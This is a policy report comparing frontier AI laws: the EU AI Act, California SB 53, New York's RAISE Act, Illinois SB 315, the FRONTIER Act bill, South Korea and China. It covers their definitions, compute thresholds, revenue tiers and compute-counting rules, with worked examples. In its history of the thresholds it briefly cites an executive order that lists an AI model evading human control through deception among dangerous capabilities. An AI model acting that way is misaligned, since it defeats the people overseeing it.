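# Regulating Frontier AI Across Borders: Common Definitions and the Lessons of the EU AI Act

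## Two kinds of AI rule and the questions between governments

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs the most capable AI models of their time and the companies that train them. The European Union adopted the first comprehensive statute, the AI Act, in 2024. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act late that year, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. All of these laws depend on a few basic terms (model, system, developer, deployer, training compute) whose meanings sometimes differ from law to law.

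A developer that sells access to the same model in the EU, California and South Korea can face different duties in each place. Suppose training took about 3.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, well short of the largest runs. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so it classes the model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and the developer owes the AI Act's heaviest model duties. In California the model has no special legal name, and the developer owes nothing under the state's frontier law, which starts at 10^26 operations. South Korea's safety duties for very large AI also start at 10^26, but they apply to "AI systems" rather than models. Korean law also sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, whatever the model's size.

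### Models, systems and training compute

Engineers call the numbers in that file parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's outputs are good enough. The model's architecture determines how they combine with an input to produce an output. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The same model may draft a contract, debug a program and answer a customer's question about a parcel, whereas a spam filter, which also has parameters, only filters spam.

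Hardly anyone uses an AI model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model with a chat window, standing instructions, filters and tools. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose defining a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. They screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". The EU AI Act has the same imbalance, since it defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not the underlying term "AI model".

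The distinction between an AI model and the system built on it matters when a regulator has to order a remedy or a court has to assign blame. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the authority acted on the system, while the data may well have stayed embedded in the model. In the AlienChat case, a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app that produced obscene material. It placed no blame on the underlying model because components the developers had added at the system level had drawn the material out.

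Agents make it harder to separate rules for models from rules for systems. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that products such as OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw, which let a model operate a computer, are systems and not frontier models, and concludes that model-level rules will not cover them. This is slightly overstated, because California's law counts harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model materially contributed to it. But Sexton is right about firms that build only the surrounding software and train no models, since they have no duties under that law.

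Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are sums and products of numbers with decimal points). Sexton's comparison is with an abacus: compute is roughly how many times the beads move. For a standard language model there is a rule of thumb,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is the model in the example above.

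A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 3,170 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025 and that only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. Both counts will have risen since. Compute measures the resources used to train a model and, taken alone, is a poor guide to what the model can do.

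### Developers and deployers

A model's developer is whoever trains it. The EU Act uses a similar term, "provider", for whoever develops a model and places it on the market. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system in its own work. Suppose a software firm in Munich builds a loan-scoring tool on the example model and sells it to a bank. Under the EU Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of a system, and the bank is the deployer. Each has its own duties. Of the three, California's frontier law can apply only to the developer.

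Comparing the texts by searching for words can mislead, because "deploy" means different things in California and Europe. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, to "deploy" is to "make a frontier model available to a third party". The deployer is therefore the seller in California, whereas in Europe it is the customer. New York's law uses the verb in the same sense as California's.

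### Rules on models and rules on uses

Rules on models are based on what a model can do. They apply to the developer, often before the model is sold, and suit dangers that exist wherever the model is used, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Rules on uses are based on what someone does with AI. They suit harms such as unfair rejection by a CV-sorting tool, which can hurt thousands of applicants even if the tool took very little compute to train. A compute threshold would not cover such a tool, and regulators' lists of sensitive business uses do not include making pathogens.

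The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule, but the rules for models were added late. Uuk (2026) traces their development in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses, with strict obligations for a system that screens job applicants and none for a spam filter. By that August, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had warned that the draft did not address models that cut across all the categories. Slovenia, then chairing the council of member states, suggested treating these models separately in November 2021, and France developed the idea in 2022. The member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems late in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament added a tiered regime for foundation models (a near-synonym for general-purpose models) in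 June 2023, and negotiators merged the two positions that December. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the claim that it saw the gap first, but the sequence of drafts supports the main point that work on model rules began a year before ChatGPT.

The Act now has two halves. The half on models requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have to do only the last two, unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, run adversarial tests on them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

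The Act's rules on uses have their own tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next tier covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assisting in surgery and deciding who gets a loan. The Munich firm's tool is in that tier. It would be there even if the firm had built it on a tiny model of its own, and the developer of the large model would owe the model duties even without any sales to banks.

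American legislators have mostly kept the two kinds of rule in separate statutes. The state frontier laws regulate models. For misuse of ordinary AI, Sexton points to the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. The EU's newest ban addresses much the same harm by prohibiting the AI systems that generate such images, including "nudification" apps.

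### The laws and their dates

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Jurisdiction and law | What it regulates | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | Models and uses | In force, by stages | First eight bans: February 2025. Model duties: 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. Ninth ban: December 2026. High-risk duties: postponed |
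| California: SB 53 | Frontier models | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Very large AI systems and high-impact uses | In force | Passed December 2024; effective 22 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier models | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier models | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed July 2026; effective 1 January 2027, with safety-framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
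| United States: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier models | Bill | Introduced 23 July 2026; not yet on the House floor by 17 September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Voluntary testing | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement; companies can decline |

Commentators disagree about when SB 53 took effect because the statute has no general start date. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day wait. For SB 53, the 90 days from the governor's signature ended on 28 December 2025, so it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) adds that some provisions wait until 2027, but the 2027 dates in the statute apply to state bodies, which must start publishing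 annual reports and reviewing the definitions by then. Developers have had their duties since the start of 2026, and the state's emergency office has a portal for their incident reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York is confusing because it rewrote its law a few months after enacting it. The RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, would have taken effect on the ninetieth day, in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* moves the start to 1 January 2027 and replaces the body of the act, so descriptions of RAISE from the winter of 2025–26 are often wrong about both its date and its contents. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On Illinois, the law firms agree about when the duties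 begin and differ only on the date of signature, which is 6 July according to Wilson Sonsini and 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act could unsettle all three state laws. A summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier models (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill was referred to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

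### Three questions between governments

A government without a frontier AI law, such as Britain's, must first decide whether to wait for evidence. The EU is the natural place to look for it, but the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for AI models for only four months. New York and Illinois passed their laws without that evidence.

A government that does act can copy the European rules or just draw on them. Copying another government's rules is easy enough in practice. New York's amended act repeats many of California's definitions, including those of "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", nearly word for word. But no American state has yet enacted a version of the EU's rules.

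Laws can share a definition and still impose different requirements. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" identically, but a developer has 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York. Sharing definitions can also spread their ambiguities. Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions of AI systems to a few sources, chiefly texts of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and find that the ambiguities were copied with the wording. The issue is current in California, where the Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and must take thresholds in international standards into account.

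Governments that want their rules to fit together can aim for any of three results. One is harmonisation, which means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized". That description is fair for the definitions but less so for the duties, because only Illinois requires independent audits.

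Interoperability means keeping rules different but compatible, so that one piece of compliance work can satisfy several of them. For example, California and New York both require developers to publish transparency reports. Both states let developers include the report in a larger document, such as the system card that many already issue with a new model, so one well-written card can satisfy both.

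Equivalence is one jurisdiction's decision to treat compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. California's SB 53 allows this for incident reports. The state may designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent" or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then also meets California's reporting requirement. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, would apply the idea to EU rules. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet the bill's own requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article that provides for the Code of Practice.

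## What the law counts as a frontier model

The Illinois bill that would accept compliance with EU rules can help only a developer whose model both laws cover. European and American laws select models differently. A legislature can describe what a model is able to do, set a threshold, let a regulator designate particular models, or consider the company's size. The EU uses all of these except company size. The American laws combine a loose description with a threshold ten times the EU's, and use company size to decide how heavy the duties are.

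### The EU's two categories

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many tasks competently and can be built into many products. The definition applies whether the developer sells access or gives the model away. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole regulatory concept to this clause.

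The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test of "significant" generality. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech stays outside the category. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, treats 10^23 as the point where the Act's basic duties begin. That is a fair guide for a developer, but the figure is not in the Act and does not bind the courts.

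The AI Act also defines a narrower category, the general-purpose model with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. That definition sets no numerical threshold, but Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

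A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The model stays in the category unless the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, slightly oversimplifies this by describing the EU category as including any model trained above 10^25. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives the argument a provider would make, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

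That argument gets easier to make every year because Article 3(64) compares a model with the best of its time, which keep improving, while the presumption stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was at the frontier in 2023. A developer that trains one today with the same methods can reasonably argue that it no longer matches the leading models, although the presumption still covers it.

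The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria it must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the benchmark results, the model's market reach and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A popular model trained with relatively little compute could therefore face the heaviest duties.

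### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The American figure came first, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order's main definition described these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The examples it gave of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

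A company could dispute whether its model fitted that description, so the order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions. The order set a placeholder until then of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had yet crossed 10^26. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state bills had already adopted the placeholder. California, New York and Illinois left out the biological figure, as did the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act.

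EU negotiators were writing their own chapter on models at about the same time, and CSIS reports that the White House order became a benchmark for them. They chose a lower threshold, 10^25, because they wanted to regulate models that already existed, whereas the order was meant for the next generation. The Commission explained in December 2023 that this threshold would capture the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25, so the EU threshold was just below the leading models of 2023, while the American one was above them.

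Maldonado writes that there is "no strong technical basis" for these definitions. This is correct if it means that nobody had measured a jump in danger at 10^25 or 10^26. The thresholds were reasonable markers of which companies were leading in 2023, but they are now dated. Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

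Using Epoch AI's estimates for May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU presumes that the models in this second group carry systemic risk, but American frontier laws don't cover them. The total of about eighteen models above 10^25 is lower than the 30 that Sexton reported a year earlier, also from Epoch AI's data. Both counts are rough because developers rarely publish their training compute.

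### California's three terms

The choice between "or" and "and" affected which models California's first attempt at a frontier law would have covered. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went through two main definitions. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. This would have included efficient models that reached the same ability with less compute. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* at a cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the cost floor would have changed nothing at first, since any training run of that size cost more than $100 million. As chips got cheaper, though, it would have exempted models that the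 compute threshold alone would have covered.

SB 53, the law California did enact, has neither addition. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines the law's scope with three terms.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The operations include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training.

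A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. Because intended compute counts, the law applies to a developer before its training run reaches 10^26 operations. A university that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a week has not itself used 10^26 operations, so on the plain wording it is not a frontier developer. The result is similar in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

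A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a start-up that belongs to a technology giant counts as large from the beginning. The giant's revenue does not count toward the threshold if it holds only a minority stake without control.

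SB 53 covers frontier developers of any size, although CSIS mistakenly describes it as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue line. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. Most of the law's burden falls on large developers, which must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports, and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

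The basic report contains little beyond what a good product page already includes. It gives the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

All of these definitions rest on SB 53's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This wording is odd because it is close to the usual international definition of an AI *system*, and it would fit a chatbot with all its filters as well as the model inside. The confusion probably has little effect on which models the law covers, since the compute test depends on training. It could matter more when someone has to decide whether a change to the surrounding software has "substantially modified" the model.

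### New York and Illinois

New York's current definitions are in S. 8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). They match California's definitions of foundation models, frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers, and include the same odd definition of an AI model. The differences are minor. New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which will have little effect on companies that sell popular chatbots. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research. California has no such exemption, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

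Unlike California, New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The clause that sets the daily penalty refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model from a large developer.

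Illinois uses the same two thresholds. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before final passage, defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with the required compute. It omits California's reference to compute that a person "intends to use". A developer 10 per cent of the way through a very large training run is clearly a frontier developer in California, but in Illinois it could argue that it is not, because its model is not yet a frontier model. The reference to initiating training suggests that the Illinois legislature wanted the same result as California.

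*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the requirement that goes beyond the California and New York laws. The audit and the duty to register apply only to large frontier developers. The revenue threshold therefore matters more in Illinois than in the other two states, because a frontier developer that crosses it must undergo an outside audit.

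### The FRONTIER Act and company spending

The federal bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 but changes the test of company size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue *and* spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It is very large if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. Both figures are recalculated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could change tier before the end of a calendar year.

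AI developers often spend heavily for years before they sell much, and a revenue test exempts them during that period. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, gives a different reason for the change, saying that tying coverage to substantial research investment lets smaller innovators build without red tape. Both arguments are valid. Under the bill, a rich retailer that trains one frontier model as a side project could escape the large tier. A start-up that spends $1 billion of its investors' money would fall into that tier only once its revenue over three years passed $50 million, a tenth of what California's test requires in a single year.

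Each tier would add duties to those of the tier below. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also write a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their records at any time.

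### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its threshold to an Enforcement Decree, which took effect with the Act in January 2026. Under the decree, an AI system must meet three conditions: its cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced technology of its time, and its risks could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety and basic rights. In the EU, reaching the compute threshold is normally enough, and a model below it can still qualify.

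An operator whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Korean officials said at the launch that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met all the conditions. Since Epoch AI's estimates already put a few models above 10^26, the two descriptive conditions seem to be the main reason these models don't qualify, and those conditions leave a lot to the ministry's judgment.

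China has no comparable category in binding law. Its main rules for products such as chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules do not depend on training compute or on how the model ranks against its rivals. They would not apply to a developer that trained a very large model and used it only internally, whereas California's law expressly covers internal use.

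Most other governments offer few definitions to compare. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. They used California's threshold to select the jurisdictions, and it has become a common standard even among people studying countries that have not adopted it.

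The table sorts the definitions by how they bring a model into scope.

| Law | Description | Compute threshold | Designation | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose; for systemic risk, capabilities on a par with the most advanced models | Above 10^23 indicates a general-purpose model; above 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | Yes, by the Commission | Not used |
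| California, New York and Illinois | Foundation model | Above 10^26 | None | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Foundation model in interstate or foreign commerce | Above 10^26 | None | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, in two higher tiers |
| South Korea | Most advanced technology; wide and serious risk to life, safety and basic rights | At least 10^26 | None | Not used |
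| China | Generative AI service offered to the public | None | None | Not used |

### Three test cases

Definitions that look close on paper can come apart on particular models. Consider three.

Three hypothetical firms each train a model. The first has $2 billion in annual revenue and uses 3 × 10^25 operations. The second, a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and no parent company, uses 2 × 10^26. The third uses distillation, training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", in this case another company's frontier model. The student has 8 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, training it takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 2.4 × 10^23 operations.

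In the table, "basic report" means the short transparency report that all frontier developers must produce. All three firms sell their models in every jurisdiction listed.

| Law | 3 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion revenue | 2 × 10^26 operations, $100 million revenue | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk model: all model duties | Systemic-risk model: all model duties | General-purpose model: documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training summary |
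| California SB 53 | No duties | Basic report; incidents within 15 days; no misleading statements; whistleblower protection | Probably no duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No duties | Basic report; incidents within 72 hours; no misleading statements | Probably no duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | No duties | Basic report; incidents within 72 hours; no misleading statements; whistleblower protection | Probably no duties |
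| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No duties | Transparency and incident reports; with $1 billion of AI spending, also a framework, an annual audit and registration | Probably no duties |
| South Korea | No duties for very large AI | Risk management and reports to the ministry, if the system meets the other two conditions | No duties for very large AI |
| China | Service rules only | Service rules only | Service rules only |

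The firm with $2 billion in revenue faces the largest difference between the EU and the three American states. In the EU it owes every model duty, including the heaviest, and its best option is to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls well short of today's leading models. In the three states it owes nothing under the frontier laws despite its revenue, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can count as a large one.

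Some well-known companies outside the United States and China are in roughly this position. Schwab and colleagues treat France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere as boundary cases and place both below 10^26 operations on estimated compute. A firm that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations could still cross that threshold, because the US state laws add later training to the original run. Another 8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on the same model would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

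The start-up's duties depend on whether a law sets a financial threshold and what that threshold measures. The EU imposes the same duties on the start-up as on a large company. California, New York and Illinois treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it is exempt from the safety framework, the risk summaries and, in Illinois, the audit. Latham & Watkins advises companies below the revenue threshold to watch their growth, because crossing that threshold would bring these extra duties.

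The duties the start-up does have in California and New York are weakly enforced. New York's penalty clause applies where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident or keep to its framework, and Gluck's comparison describes California's civil penalty in the same terms. As a smaller frontier developer, the start-up would break the law in both states if it ignored the incident deadline, but it wouldn't face these penalties, even though its model used twice the compute that legislators considered dangerous enough to regulate.

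The federal bill could treat the start-up differently. Its revenue of $100 million in a single year already passes the $50 million test, so its AI spending would decide its tier. Suppose it trained on chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second and kept them working at 40 per cent of that rate. The run would take about 139 million chip-hours and cost roughly $280 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Spending on earlier experiments, failed runs and evaluation also counts, and researchers' pay presumably does too. Over three years the start-up could easily spend more than $1 billion, and it would then need a framework, an audit and registration that no state would require of it.

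The distilled model is the hardest of the three to classify. In the EU it falls in the lower tier, because its training compute of 2.4 × 10^23 is above the guidelines' rough test for general-purpose models but far below the upper tier's threshold of 10^25. Under the Act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, but this would not change the result unless the teacher model generated trillions of tokens. If the student were nearly as capable as its teacher, the Commission could designate it into the upper tier, a power that no American regulator has under these American laws.

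Under American law, the answer depends on how the firm made the student. If it trained a new model from scratch on the teacher's outputs, only the 2.4 × 10^23 operations in that training run count, and the firm has no duties. But developers also make small models by removing parameters from a large one and retraining what remains. That looks a lot like a "material modification" of a "preceding foundation model". If it is one, the teacher's compute would count too, and the small model could be a frontier model. An outside firm would still have no duties, in California and New York at least, because it never used 10^26 operations itself. The teacher's own developer could not rely on that argument, and the statutes do not settle whether its small model would need a transparency report.

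New York considered closing this gap. The RAISE bill as first introduced in the State Senate covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", with no minimum compute for the student model. A later version added a minimum compute cost of $5 million, according to CSIS, and the final text dropped distillation in favour of California's wording. CSIS suggests that legislators saw the weakness of naming one technique, since a developer could reach the same result by another. A Michigan bill avoids this problem by using spending thresholds. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million in compute on a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months, whatever method produced the final model.

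When California's legislature passed SB 53, it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Under the EU Act, the Commission could bring such models under the rules by its own decision, without new legislation.

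## Choosing and measuring a common test: compute, capability or company size

Even if California and the EU adopted the same compute threshold, whether the EU's 10^25 operations or California's 10^26, they would not yet have a common test. They would also need to agree on which operations to count, because their current rules differ enough that the same training run could be over the threshold in one jurisdiction and under it in the other.

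A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and 1 × 10^25 on later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, but it falls to 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 9.5 × 10^25 without the later training. Under a threshold of 10^26, the developer must publish a safety framework and meet the other duties of a large frontier developer if everything counts, but it has none of these duties if either the synthetic data or the later training is excluded.

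### Which operations count

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider testing its model against the 10^25 threshold should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, since a provider may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

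The rule on discarded samples could alone determine whether the model in the example crosses the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-billion-parameter model that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations generated about 15 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of them and counted only those, its total would fall to 9.15 × 10^25 operations.

California's count covers later training as well as the original run, but the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating data comes before training, so it doesn't count as training. The state could reply that the statute's list of what the count "shall include" need not be complete. The example model is therefore over 10^26 by the EU's method but arguably under it by California's.

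*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the most careful attempt at a counting standard outside the statutes. It proposes seven principles, mostly meant to close loopholes. A developer should count all the money and compute that go into the technical work on a project, including abandoned branches. It may leave out open resources that others provided free, and work that serves only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates, but it must file an itemised report that an auditor can check. Legislators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, apply the rules to any model that meets either one, and regularly update both the thresholds and the counting standards.

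There are two thresholds because a developer can substitute compute for money and vice versa. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. By contrast, the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of misleading accounts. DeepSeek reported direct development costs below $6 million, but V3 had learned partly from a stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure left out the cost of training R1. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) complicates the example by counting V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Even so, the EU guidelines leave a real loophole, because a provider need not count the compute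 that went into a teacher model.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own later training | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it serves only to reduce risks to society |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned | Counts |
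| Another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Counts | Counts towards the model, but not towards what the new developer has itself used | Left out |
| Safety evaluations | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out if they serve only to reduce risks to society |
| Failed experiments | Left out if people merely learn from them | Not mentioned | Counts |

The row on open models shows how an exemption can become a loophole. If a developer could ignore the compute used to train any open model it builds on, it could release its own half-finished model openly, download it again and start the count from zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count the compute used to train open models that the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

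An agreed list would not settle close cases either. The European Commission accepts any estimate the provider believes is accurate within 30 per cent. On a reported total of 1.05 × 10^26, that allows an error of 3.15 × 10^25, which is more than the compute used for the synthetic data and the later training combined.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many firms adapt a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission treats such a firm as a provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, which the Commission sees as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this threshold as a fixed rule, but its guidelines call it only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could depart from it in an unusual case.

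The test is a fraction because the same change costs more on a bigger model. When a firm retrains the whole of a model, the number of parameters N appears in both halves of the fraction and cancels out, which leaves the amounts of data:

C(modification) / C(original) ≈ D(modification) / D(original).

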